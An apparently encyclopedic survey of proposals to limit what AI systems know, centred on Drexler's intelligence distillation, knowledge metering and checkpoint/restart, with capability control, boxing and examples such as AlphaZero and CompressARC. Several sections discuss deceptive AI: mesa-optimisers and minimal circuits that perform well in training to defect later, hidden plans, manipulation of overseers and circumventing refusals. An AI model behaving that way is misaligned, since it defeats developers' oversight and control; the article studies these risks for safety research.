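# Limiting what AI systems know: initial content, training input and memory between tasks

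## What an AI system knows and the three points at which it can be limited

Limiting what an AI system knows is an approach to AI safety in which developers restrict the information a system holds, rather than its goals or the actions open to it. They can do this when they build the system, by giving it very little initial information; while it learns, by choosing what to show it; and between tasks, by erasing what it learned from the last one. Drexler (2015) proposed all three restrictions in a technical report, *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, as a way to use very capable problem-solvers without creating powerful agents, that is, systems that form long-range plans and act on them in the world.

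Here, a system "knows" a fact if it contains information that lets it produce the fact or act on it. The word does not imply belief or consciousness. The case for restricting knowledge starts from the idea that a system cannot use a fact it neither has nor can work out, and the main difficulty is judging what it can work out.

### Where the information sits

Most present-day AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a very large number of multiplications and additions. The numbers they multiply by are called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then hold whatever the network has learned from training. Before training, the weights are usually random, so they contain no facts about the world. At that stage, the designers supply the algorithm, which consists of the network's layout and the rule by which training changes the weights.

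An AI system's trained weights are much larger than its algorithm. Drexler noted in 2015 that a deep learning system could have a compact specification, train on gigabytes of data and produce megabytes of opaque numbers. The difference in size has since grown. A language model with seven billion weights, at 16 bits each, fills 14 gigabytes, while the program that defines the network is still short enough for one person to read.

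Developers often take a trained model and train it further instead of starting from random numbers. The model's starting content then includes everything the earlier training put there. So what a system starts with depends on which stage of training is counted as the start.

A system also holds information outside its weights. The context is the text or other input that a model can read while it works on the current task. Reading it does not change the weights. If a user pastes a price list into the context, the model can quote from it, but not in a new conversation without the list. Models can also learn new tasks from a few worked examples in the context. Many systems can write notes or files and read them later, which lets information outlast the task that produced it.

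A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state from which its operators can restart it. A file of weights is enough for a bare network. If the system also keeps notes, restoring the weights without restoring the notes does not bring back the earlier state.

People can read notes and contexts, at least in principle, but nobody can read a list of seven billion weights and say what the model knows. This is why so much of the work on limiting knowledge concerns a system's inputs, which people may still be able to inspect.

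### Bits and description length

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The description length of an object, such as a program or a trained model, is the number of bits needed to specify it in an agreed code.

Suppose that someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and wants to send the results, in order, to a friend. A plain code writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails and costs 1,000 bits, whatever the results. Now suppose that 900 of the tosses came up heads. A code designed for a coin with that bias can spend fewer bits on the common result and more on the rare one. The ideal cost of an outcome with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, which makes about 0.152 bits for a head and 3.32 for a tail. (No single symbol takes up 0.152 of a bit, but a code that treats the whole sequence as one message comes very close to the average.) The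 tosses then cost

900 × log₂(1/0.9) + 100 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 137 + 332 = 469 bits.

The friend cannot decode the message without knowing the bias, so the sender has to state that too. A thousand tosses determine the bias only to within about a percentage point, so stating it more precisely would be wasteful. Stating it takes roughly ½ log₂(1,000), or 5 bits. The total is about 474 bits, less than half the length of the plain code.

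The principle of minimum description length (MDL) is to prefer the model that minimises the total bits needed to describe the model and the data given the model. This guards against mistaking chance variation for a real pattern. If the coin had come up heads 510 times, the fitted code would have needed 999.7 bits for the tosses and 5 for the bias, slightly more than the plain code, so the fair coin would have remained the preferred model.

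Drexler adapts this measure to search for the shortest *learner*, a system that people judge by its ability to acquire skills and knowledge rather than by those it already has. He replaces the second term of the sum with a requirement that the system pass a range of tests after studying suitable material. A learner that can pick up any language does not need a dictionary, and dictionaries are bulky, so a search for the shortest such learner will tend to exclude them. Vocabulary and the mass of the electron are both examples of contingent knowledge, facts that could have been otherwise and that reasoning alone therefore cannot supply.

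In practice, the "minimum" length is the shortest that anyone has managed to construct, because no procedure can find the shortest program for an arbitrary object. The length also depends on the code, which Drexler leaves open. He thinks descriptions in terms of Turing machines (the simplest theoretical model of a computer) are unsuitable for practical purposes, and suggests a high-level language that can call on a library of ready-made algorithms. Each algorithm would then add only as many bits as its number in the library. But a short reference can point to a large entry, so a small figure for the learner would be weak evidence that it contains little information unless someone had also checked the library.

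### Drexler's report and its assumptions

The report began as a talk on 4 December 2014 at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there, suggested that Drexler write a short summary, and the text followed in April 2015. By his own account, Drexler had outlined strategies for managing untrustworthy AI systems in about 1990 to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research and then the chair of his doctoral committee. Minsky told him to write them up, but Drexler put it off for some 25 years.

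Drexler wrote for readers of *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines far more capable than people might pursue goals of their own and that an adequate solution could be a long time coming. The report asks what to do if the machines arrive first. It assumes four things:

- AI has reached the point where AI systems can improve AI systems, rapidly and without an evident limit.
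- The contents and workings of the resulting systems are opaque.
- Pressure to use them is strong enough that people will use them widely.
- Nobody has a complete solution to the problem of superintelligent agents.

These conditions are meant as a hard case, and the methods could also work in an easier one. Opacity shapes the proposal most, because it rules out looking inside a system to see what is there.

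Drexler makes a further assumption after the numbered four, and it deserves as much attention. He supposes that AI becomes able to improve AI before it becomes a dangerous agent, or at least that developers can achieve this order by returning to an early, harmless checkpoint and proceeding differently. He needs this assumption so that the safeguards do not have to work against a system that is trying to defeat them. If the order were reversed and no safe checkpoint existed, developers would be asking a hostile system to help build its replacement.

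From this starting point the report contrasts two courses of development, step by step.

| Path to an unsafe agent | Path to low-risk tools |
|---|---|
| AI improves AI in an open-ended, unguided way | AI improves AI in measured steps that developers can repeat |
| A superintelligent system emerges | The process yields superintelligent learners with minimal content |
| The system gains broad knowledge of the world | Developers tutor the learners in specialised knowledge |
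| It develops explicit, long-range goals | The resulting systems explore solutions to given problems |
| It plans action on a global scale | They compute with the resources assigned to them |
| It finds effective means and carries out its plans | They finish their tasks by delivering answers |

Both columns contain superintelligence, even though the systems on the right know so little, because Drexler uses the word for superhuman ability to learn and for the competence that may result, without implying that a given system is competent at anything in particular. He points out that an infant counts as intelligent because of what it can learn. The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, had defined an ultraintelligent machine in 1965 as one that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.

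The right-hand path might buy time for research, give people practical experience with advanced systems, and let them use superhuman problem-solvers to work out how to control superhuman agents. He does not claim that it solves the underlying problem.

### How the three limits fit together

Intelligence distillation, Drexler's term for producing the most compact system that can still learn in general, limits what the algorithm and starting weights contain. Knowledge metering limits what training adds by controlling and auditing the information a learner receives. Checkpoint/restart limits what the system retains by starting every task from the same saved state, so nothing it read or wrote down during one task remains for the next.

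Each limit depends on the others. Metering training input achieves little if the system already holds the facts in question, and a careful curriculum is no use if the system can assemble a picture of the world from many successive tasks. Restarting the system between tasks prevents it from accumulating knowledge, but it can still read everything in its current task. Drexler accepts that in some fields a task will reveal a good deal about apparently unrelated matters.

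He lists two further techniques. Focused curricula turn copies of the empty learner into specialists, each taught one domain from selected material. Modular architectures join specialists into systems broad enough to be useful. He sees this joining as the scheme's main weakness. He says the techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, since someone could combine narrow specialists into a system with unconstrained abilities. When FHI announced the report, it also described the range of safe applications as an open question.

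### Stunting and capability control

Bostrom's book had already included ideas of this kind. It sorts the ways of controlling an advanced AI into two groups, capability control and motivation selection. According to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, capability control restricts what an AI can do, and motivation selection restricts what it wants to do. One form of capability control is stunting, which means hampering the system itself, for example by running it on slow hardware, cutting its memory or narrowing the data it can process.

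John Danaher, in a summary of Bostrom's chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), explains Bostrom's concern that stunting an AI too much produces just another piece of dumb software, while a system stunted too little can overcome its handicaps. Bostrom was no more confident about depriving an AI of data. Even if it were given only facts about peptide chemistry, which might seem a severe restriction, an intelligent enough system could draw out their implications, including for other fields where nobody had noticed a connection. It might also work some things out by pure reasoning.

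Drexler's proposal, a kind of data deprivation, addresses one half of the dilemma better than the other. Slow hardware makes a system worse at everything, whereas a learner with no knowledge of politics can still, if the scheme works, be superb at aerodynamics, so the restriction need not turn it into dumb software. Drexler has less of an answer to the worry about inference. He thinks the bounds on what a system could infer will sometimes be clear, but concedes that they may be extraordinarily hard to judge when informal knowledge of the world is involved.

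*Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares capability control with slowing down AI research: it helps while people look for something better, but an unrestrained AI may overtake a restrained one as soon as somebody else is less careful. The notes add that this could be too pessimistic, because a restrained AI might be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or might help the world reach a more stable position. Drexler's hopes for his problem-solvers are close to this second view.

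### Three layers in current work

By 2026 the discussion had moved from imagined superintelligence to language models that companies had already built. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should treat capability control as a goal separate from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. What is appropriate for a model to do often depends on context, and attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as, for example, an educational one. Capability control, as they use the term, sets hard limits that hold in every context, even when someone is trying to break them.

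The available methods can be grouped into three layers. Data-based control shapes what a model trains on. Developers can filter data by collecting as much as possible and then removing selected documents or passages, or curate it by first deciding which abilities the model should have and then gathering data for those. They can also generate artificial data. Learning-based control changes the model's weights or internal activity, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests or to "unlearn" a subject. System-based control puts safeguards around the finished model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, monitors that read its written reasoning, and rules about which information may reach which tools.

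Drexler's techniques fit this classification only partly. Knowledge metering belongs in the data layer, and a focused curriculum is close to what the 2026 paper calls curation. Checkpoint/restart would fit best in the system layer, though the paper's four families of system controls do not include clearing a system's memory. Distillation has no real counterpart, because the paper deals with models that have learned from broad data, whereas Drexler wanted to start with a learner that had not.

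The classification is most useful here for a distinction that applies across its layers, between *suppressing* a capability and *removing* it. A model that has learned to refuse questions about pathogens may still hold the answers in its weights, and further training can often bring them out again. Siddiqui and colleagues report that even unlearning can leave traces from which the knowledge re-emerges. Data-based control aims to produce a model that never had the knowledge, but developers must identify almost all the data that gives rise to a capability, and the model may still put the capability together from harmless facts. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that no layer is sufficient alone.

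### Limiting knowledge and limiting action

An AI system can know a great deal and be allowed to do very little. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the Oracle AI, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. This definition does not limit what the oracle knows, and it might have read every book ever printed. Conversely, a program that controls a factory robot may know only the positions of the robot's joints and can still injure someone.

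Boxing, another of Bostrom's forms of capability control, limits both what a system can learn and what it can do. Danaher describes an extreme version in which an AI receives questions by teletype and may reply only "yes" or "no". Bostrom doubted such arrangements because the people communicating with the AI can be manipulated. Restricting knowledge is relevant to this concern because manipulating people requires some knowledge of them, and Drexler meant many of his specialists to have none. He also limited what they can do by giving them fixed interfaces that accept a task description and return a result in the notation of the field, such as a mathematical expression.

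The two kinds of limit also tend to fail differently. Someone who gets past a filter or talks a model out of a refusal can at once reach everything the model knows, but can't get knowledge the model lacks until somebody supplies it. Leaving knowledge out works only as long as the system can't look it up. A model with a web search tool can read much of what its developers left out of its training data, so developers who rely on this method also have to restrict what the model can access.

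## Producing a learner that starts with almost no knowledge

In 2015 a developer could get a system with almost no knowledge by starting from random weights. Drexler had a later stage in mind, when AI systems have rewritten one another many times and their knowledge may have become entangled with their ability to learn. Intelligence distillation is his method for separating the two again. An AI system does the rewriting, and developers judge the result by how short it is. (The name invites confusion with *knowledge distillation*, a common technique in which engineers train a small network to imitate a large one. That technique passes knowledge on, whereas Drexler wants to leave it behind.)

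### The Improve operator

Drexler writes the procedure as an operator that takes two AI systems and a metric and returns a new system:

Improve(base AI, object AI, metric) → new AI

The base AI rewrites the object AI. The metric defines what counts as an improvement and always includes a set of tasks that the new system has to perform. If the metric rewards better performance on a broad range of tasks, the operator returns a smarter AI. This is what people usually mean by AI improving AI.

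Developers can also ask for something smaller. The base AI then shortens the object AI for as long as the result still performs the tasks adequately. In the final version of the operator, one AI fills both roles, and description length is the measure of size:

Improve(initial AI, initial AI, metric(tasks, minimum description length)) → distilled AI

The tasks ensure that the distilled AI, like the initial one, can learn without a fixed limit and can improve other AI systems. The length measure ensures that the distilled AI is the most compact such system the initial AI could build with the resources available.

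Drexler treats producing a shorter system as an ordinary engineering task for an AI that can already produce smarter ones. Such an AI could write a compact program that can learn chess, or one that can learn to beat IBM's Watson at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and writing a compact general learner is a harder task of the same kind. The initial AI does not have to modify itself, because it writes a separate program. If developers suspect the initial AI of behaving strategically, they can return to an earlier, harmless checkpoint and add distillation steps as they repeat the development. This all depends on Drexler's assumption that AI can improve AI before it becomes dangerous.

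### Why the tests come after the teaching

Suppose the tasks include a French exam. If the system takes the exam without lessons, it can pass only if it already contains French, so the search for the shortest system will return one with a compressed French dictionary and grammar built in. If the system takes the same exam after a French course, it can learn the vocabulary from the course. The built-in dictionary then adds unnecessary length, so the search favors removing it.

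In symbols, let |L| be the description length of a learner L, and let L(c) be the system that results from teaching L the curriculum c. The search is then to

minimise |L| subject to score(L(cᵢ), tᵢ) ≥ s for every i,

where tᵢ is the test that follows curriculum cᵢ and s is the pass mark. Facts in the curriculum are free because only |L| counts towards the total, while facts in the learner cost bits.

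The arrangement works only if the curricula teach everything the tests require. If every physics course is in English and no course teaches English, the learner has to keep its knowledge of English. Nobody would have decided to include that knowledge, and nobody would see it, because the product is opaque. The tests also have to cover enough subjects. With only three, the shortest solution may be a system that can learn those three and nothing else. As the number of subjects grows, separate methods for each take up more space, until a single general method is shorter.

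In Drexler's procedure, developers expand the distilled learner with general lessons in how to learn before specialised teaching begins. They control and record these lessons as they do all others. Some of the ability to learn can therefore come from the lessons instead of the learner, so one learner may be shorter than another merely because it needs longer lessons. Drexler calls the concept of learning to learn "elastic", and lists it among the matters that developers have to settle before they can define the length measure.

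### What compactness removes and what it leaves

Vocabulary is Drexler's main example of what distillation would drop. A list of 20,000 English words averaging eight letters takes about 750,000 bits (94 kilobytes) in a simple code. A learner without the list can't recover it by thinking hard, because nothing in logic favours one language over another. Drexler asks whether its guesses would produce a dictionary of Chinese, English, Klingon or Chicomuceltec (an extinct Mayan language).

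He takes human infants as evidence that a learner can do without such content. Infants start with no words or particular grammar, yet they can learn any language. He says they have strong *priors*, or built-in expectations, about the abstract structure of language, but very weak ones about its concrete content. Because some of them grow up to become professors, he concludes that general mechanisms and unspecific priors are enough for open-ended learning.

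Drexler extends the argument to most of the content of academic fields such as the biosciences, and to chemistry, which depends on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. But unlike a vocabulary, the electron's mass to eight digits takes only about 27 bits, plus a few more for the power of ten. It also helps to determine the size of atoms and the strength of chemical bonds, so a system that already had the right equations could calculate a good deal of chemistry from it. The number of bits in a fact is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is. Pressure for compactness acts strongly on dictionaries but hardly affects single numbers, so a search that stops a few bytes short of the minimum could easily leave some of those numbers in place.

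Drexler expects a distilled learner to retain, perhaps only implicitly, knowledge that belongs to mathematics, computer science, logic, statistics and systems science. Some of this knowledge is part of how the system learns, since generalising from examples involves some form of statistics. The rest is hard to remove because the learner could derive it again from very little information. For example, a program of a few lines can print a million digits of π, so deleting a stored table of the digits doesn't make them unavailable. A distilled learner could likewise rediscover general methods for finding flaws in software, but not which software a particular bank uses.

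### Plans about the outside world

Drexler applies the same reasoning to plans, which matter more for safety than dictionaries do. His argument has four premises:

1. A system needs information to represent a plan.
2. A plan that is both specific and directed at the outside world must contain a substantial amount of contingent information, such as which people, places or computer networks it involves.
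3. A system does not need that information in order to learn in general.
4. Distillation tends to remove information that the tasks do not require.

It follows that distillation will tend to remove such plans.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the third holds if the developers have chosen the tests and curricula well. Whether the fourth holds depends on how close the search comes to the true minimum. Suppose the distilled learner is one megabyte long, and this is 1% more than necessary. The surplus is about 10,000 bytes, enough for a detailed set of instructions of about 1,700 words in uncompressed English.

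Nobody could easily check how much surplus there was. Computer scientists have studied a much simpler version of the problem, which is to find the size of the smallest circuit that computes a completely specified function. *The Non-Hardness of Approximating Circuit Size* (Allender, Ilango and Vafa, 2021) explains that it is still unknown whether even this version belongs to the large class of NP-hard problems, for which no efficient method is known, and that the question is closely related to other long-standing ones. Earlier work also gives evidence that even somewhat rough estimates of the size are hard to compute. Drexler promises only the most compact system that the initial AI could construct, so the strength of the fourth premise depends on that AI's skill at compression.

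He raises the objection that, in an adversarial situation, a plan might be deliberately hidden in machinery the learner needs, so that nobody could identify it and cut it out. He replies that a superintelligent rewriter would not have to cut it out, since it could presumably build a new, compact structure that does the same job. "Needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded," he writes. Similarly, a programmer who inherits an unreadable sorting routine can write a new one, check that it sorts, and delete the old one along with anything hidden in it.

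The reply is a good one for jobs as easy to specify as sorting. General learning is harder to specify, and the rewriter has to know how to build it from scratch. If the only working method it can find is the tangled one, it has to keep that method. The reply also depends on the rewriter trying to produce a clean replacement, which again requires that the situation not be adversarial.

A larger gap in the argument is that it addresses only plans, and a system can have a goal before it has a plan. "Make as many copies of yourself as possible" names no person or place and takes very few bits to state. A system with that goal could form its plans later, from whatever facts its teachers supplied. Drexler uses infants as his example of learners without content, but infants have goals. He recalls Minsky telling him that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water.

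### Short programs that pursue goals

Selection for shortness might even favour systems with goals. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term *mesa-optimization* for the case in which a learned model is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possibilities for those that do best by some objective. Developers select the model for its results, so its objective may differ from theirs.

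In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Evan Hubinger (2019) gave a reason to expect this from short programs in particular. He argued that many powerful optimisers have short descriptions, because a simple objective and a simple search procedure can make use of a vast amount of computation. The shortest program that succeeds at a sufficiently complex task may well be one of these optimisers. Many of them would perform well during training because being selected would benefit them, for example by giving them a later chance to act on their own objectives. Since most simple objectives are not the ones developers want, he concluded that the shortest successful program is unlikely to share the developers' aims. He warned that the argument does not carry over straightforwardly to actual machine learning. However, it fits distillation better than ordinary training, because Drexler explicitly asks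 for the shortest program and open-ended learning is a very complex task.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an extreme version of this worry in a 2016 blog post about the *universal prior*, a theoretical method of prediction devised by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. The method combines the predictions of all the programs that could have produced the data so far, giving a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ. A program that is ten bits shorter therefore counts 1,024 times as much.

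Christiano argued that some very short programs specify whole universes with simple physical laws, and that running such a program for billions of simulated years adds nothing to its length. Intelligent beings may evolve inside. If they discover that their physics is simple, they may conclude that their universe carries noticeable weight in the universal prior and that somebody elsewhere could be using the prior to make decisions. They would then have a motive to make their universe's output match that person's data for a while and later mislead the person. The straightforward program for predicting the data is not much shorter, because it must pick out, say, one particular camera on one particular planet. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) restates the argument and gives the choice of which program to write and run next as an example of a decision that such beings might want to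 influence. An AI carrying out Drexler's Improve operator would be making that choice.

Critics doubt that the beings could do it. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* argues that they can't see how their universe produces output. In one example, each of 80 instructions writes a 0, writes a 1 or does nothing. That leaves 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which the beings can't reduce by observing their universe from inside. Christiano replied in the same discussion that they don't need to identify the right rule because they could target many at once, for example by controlling the highest-energy events in their universe. He thinks more rules would pick up such signals than would read one ordinary camera.

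In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist raised a different doubt, about whether the beings could understand the prior well enough to manipulate it with far less computing power than it takes to run it. A commenter on the post replied that such gaps are common because algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) came to take the argument more seriously but kept many reservations.

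Distillation doesn't depend on who is right about this, because the scenario requires programs that can run for an unlimited time. An initial AI has to test its candidate learners, and it can't test one that first simulates the history of a universe. The example still shows that a program's length doesn't limit how much it computes, so a short learner won't necessarily behave simply.

### Counting computation as well as length

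Christiano blamed "too much compute" for the trouble with the universal prior, which suggests selecting for little computation instead. In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) asked what happens if one looks for the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates, such as AND and NOT. A program can repeat one line a billion times, but a circuit needs new gates for each repetition, so a small circuit can't perform a long computation.

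He used the word *daemon* for a goal-directed system that performs a task because doing so serves its own ends, and that may stop when it no longer does. His intuition was that the smallest circuit would not contain one. A daemon has to work out whether it should predict well. A circuit that skipped this reasoning and had the answer "yes" built in would be smaller, and its answer could never change.

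Christiano had no proof, and he pointed out that "daemon" lacked a precise definition. He also saw a technical obstacle, which is that no efficient procedure can take apart a cryptographically scrambled circuit and return a smaller one that still solves the problem. This matters for Drexler's remark about discarding structures without understanding them, because a simpler replacement may exist that no one, not even a very capable AI, has a practical way to find.

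In the comments, a reader observed that evolution gave people goals that helped their ancestors to reproduce, such as eating tasty food, without making reproduction the goal. A system with goals like these doesn't reason its way to good performance, so there is no reasoning for a smaller circuit to skip. Christiano agreed that his argument covered only systems that perform well as a means to something else. He thought the kind the reader described was more likely to arise but much easier to deal with, because developers can test it in a wide range of situations and it has no motive to wait for a chance to defect unnoticed.

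Hubinger's 2019 post gives a conditional answer to the question about circuits. Hubinger assumes that the smallest circuit that reaches a certain average score on a set of tasks works by searching for a good *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, and then following it. He also assumes that the search finds a deceptive policy on at least one of the tasks. If the set is combined into a single large task that begins by presenting one of the original tasks, the average score stays the same, so the same circuit is still the smallest one that reaches it. Under these assumptions, there is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit sometimes behaves deceptively.

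A commenter noticed that the proof doesn't depend on what deception is and would work equally well for any other property, so the conclusion depends on the two assumptions. Another commenter disputed the first, asking why the smallest circuit would search for a policy instead of having a good one built in. Hubinger answered that stored solutions take up more space as the number of problems grows, so a learning algorithm eventually takes less. The critic accepted that a giant table of answers would fail on an unlimited range of problems, but still expected a collection of good direct methods to beat learning.

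For Drexler's learner, the first assumption is much easier to accept. His tests require it to acquire skills from lessons, so some learning must happen inside it. The second assumption remains open. A later commenter under Christiano's post, apparently Christiano himself, finds Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing but asks whether the search for small circuits causes the problem or merely fails to prevent it. In Drexler's scheme, the risk would then come mostly from what the learner builds while its teachers instruct it. A distilled system with no aims could still produce a specialist that has some, so developers would have to examine the specialist too.

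### Choosing the description language

Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of any object's shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, because a translator between the two languages has a fixed length. This hardly matters for very large objects, but a distilled learner is supposed to be tiny, and the translator could be longer than the learner. Which of two learners is more compact could therefore depend on which of two reasonable languages is used.

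Drexler's suggestion of a library of ready-made algorithms makes the choice matter more. Ten bits are enough to refer to any entry in a library of 1,024. If one entry is a trained language model of 14 gigabytes, a learner can include the whole model by using only those ten bits. Drexler allows the algorithms to be opaque, which makes such an entry hard to rule out by inspection. Developers could count the full length of each entry the first time a learner uses it, or admit only short, readable entries, but either rule would make the library less convenient.

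They also have to decide how to penalize running time. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that the universal prior assigns high probability to data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed a measure based on the fastest way of computing them. A related approach adds the logarithm of the number of steps to the length of the program, so doubling the running time adds one bit. This penalty is mild, since a computation of 10¹²⁰ steps, far beyond any conceivable machine, would add about 400 bits, less than a line of text. A fixed limit is much stricter. A comment on Wyeth's post describes a version of universal prediction that admits only programs below a set length and running time, and is still roughly independent of the choice of programming language.

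A stricter limit may also work against deception. Hubinger noted that a deceptive program, unlike an honest one, has to spend time checking whether training is over. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of his later and admittedly speculative views, also describes deceptive models as slower than well-intentioned ones. It adds, however, that developers who favour low computation would probably end up with less capable systems.

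In distillation, a time limit could also leave extra knowledge in the learner. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, yet chess programs store many terabytes of solved endgames because working them out during a game would take too long. A learner with limited time may similarly need to keep results that it could in principle derive. If the limit also covers the lessons, the learner may have to keep vocabulary too, because it would not have time to learn the words. With a very generous limit, it can leave all of this out, but the search then also allows short programs that run long enough to become something their developers did not intend.

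## How far existing systems separate learning ability from knowledge

When Drexler proposed distillation, he pointed out that machine learning researchers already separated knowledge from learning ability. They trained empty learners on known datasets, which let other people reproduce their results and use the same learner for different purposes. Since then, a few systems have started with almost no knowledge and become very good at board games or puzzles. Language models are much more general, but they learn skills and facts in the same training and store both in the same weights. Researchers have only partly managed to separate the two.

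### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learns board games by playing against itself. Given a position, its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these numbers to decide which sequences of moves to explore. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the designers supplied no knowledge of the games except the rules, and AlphaZero began by playing at random. Within 24 hours it had reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and had beaten a world-champion program at each.

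AlphaZero needed a great deal of practice to learn chess. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that it reached superhuman play after about 20 million games, which took four hours, and beat Stockfish, the best chess program of the time, after about 44 million. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need about 2,300 years to play the first 20 million.

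AlphaZero fits Drexler's description of a learner well, because its general ability to learn is in the design and its knowledge of each game is in the weights. The same design learned chess, shogi and Go, but it needed separate training for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

However, board games are an unusually favourable case, because a program that has the rules can generate its own experience and score the results. AlphaZero therefore shows that a learner does not need to be given knowledge that follows from the rules, but not how well it would do in a field with many facts that cannot be derived from rules.

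### CompressARC

CompressARC learns from far less experience. It attempts ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by moving every object one cell to the right. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) trained a network of 76,000 weights on one puzzle at a time, restarting from random weights each time so that nothing carried over between puzzles.

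They apply the minimum description length (MDL) principle by looking for the shortest program that prints all of a puzzle's grids, including the missing answer, for which any content is allowed. A program that uses the puzzle's hidden rule can be much shorter than one that stores the grids cell by cell, and applying the same rule to the missing grid probably adds the least length to the program.

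Searching through all possible programs would take far too long, so Liao and Gu fix a template and leave some blanks in it. The template draws a set of random numbers, called z, and passes them through the network, which assigns a probability to each colour in each cell. The template then picks colours at random according to those probabilities. A computer's "random" numbers all follow from a starting number, or seed, so a well-chosen pair of seeds makes the program print exactly the right grids. Unlikely results need longer seeds. The expected length of the two seeds gives the quantity that training minimises:

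L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy(network output, known grids).

The first term is the information in z, measured as the extra bits needed to specify numbers from a distribution fitted to this puzzle, N(μ, Σ), instead of from the standard bell curve, N(0, I). The second term is the number of bits needed to correct the network's output. It is the sum of log₂(1/p) over the known cells, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right colour. A cell needs 3.32 bits if ten colours are equally likely, and 0.0145 bits if the right colour has a probability of 99%. The missing grid adds no bits, because the network's output there doesn't need correcting. Training adjusts μ, Σ and the weights 2,000 times, each time in the direction that lowers L. The network's final output for the missing grid is the answer.

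L only approximates the length of a program. The main algorithm charges nothing for the weights, although the finished program would have to contain them, and at 16 bits each they come to about 1.2 million bits. A ten-by-ten grid takes 332 bits in a plain code. (*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the yearly competition built around the benchmark, does mention a penalty on the network as part of the derivation.)

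CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles, with two guesses and about 20 minutes of computing per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. A standard image-processing network that Liao and Gu trained under the same restriction solved 0.75%. In one puzzle, lines divide a grid into boxes whose colours depend on their position. After CompressARC trained on this puzzle, only four of the 18 parts of z still held any information. People can rarely read a trained network's knowledge directly, but Liao and Gu could see that two of these parts gave the positions of the lines and that another was a table matching colours to directions.

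Systems with broad training do far better. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% in 2024, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the competition, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that the language model of that name scored 97.5%. These models were tested on a different set of puzzles than CompressARC was, and they are vastly larger and use much more computing power, so the gap in scores doesn't measure the value of knowledge alone.

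CompressARC also has built-in knowledge, even though its weights start out random. Liao and Gu designed the network so that recolouring, rotating or flipping a puzzle, or reordering its examples, changes the output in the corresponding way. The network therefore doesn't have to learn that these changes usually don't matter. They also added layers for operations suited to grids, such as shifting a pattern by one cell, and used the benchmark's training puzzles to help design them. These layers also limit what the network can do, so it can continue a pattern over a short distance but not a long one.

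An even clearer example of knowledge put in by hand, from Liao and Gu's own comparison table, is a program that searches through rules by brute force. It scored 40% on a private set of puzzles with no training data, but its developers had to decide which rules it would search. Measuring how little a learner starts with requires counting what is in its source code, and nobody has minimised that for CompressARC. Drexler wanted a short description of the learner itself, whereas Liao and Gu look for one of each puzzle.

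### Language models with their facts kept elsewhere

Nobody can write out the rules of the world the way they can write out the rules of chess, so language models learn from text, which is full of facts. Several groups have tried to let a model learn from text without storing those facts. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769 in Ajaccio". The general knowledge that people have birthplaces is useful in many other sentences, while "Ajaccio" is useful in very few.

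They had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark facts of this kind in 1,000 documents, and used the results to train smaller models that marked the rest of a Wikipedia corpus. This gave a database of 54.6 million entries, each with a thing, a relation and a value. In the training text, a request to the database precedes each marked fact. Training rewards the model for making the right request and for continuing the text correctly once the database returns the value. It does not reward the model for predicting the value itself, so it puts little pressure on the model to store the value in its weights.

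In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the written requests with lists of numbers taken from inside the network, and let the database hold any short passage of text. They also call such systems *limited* memory language models. Both groups then switched the database off to see what the weights still contained. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or, for biographies, the percentage of stated facts that a reference source supports.

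| Model and test | Ordinary model of the same size | Database on | Database off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM (382 million weights), writing biographies | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| LMLM, completing factual statements | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Co-LMLM (360 million weights), trivia questions | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Co-LMLM, hard factual questions | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| Co-LMLM, completing factual statements | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |

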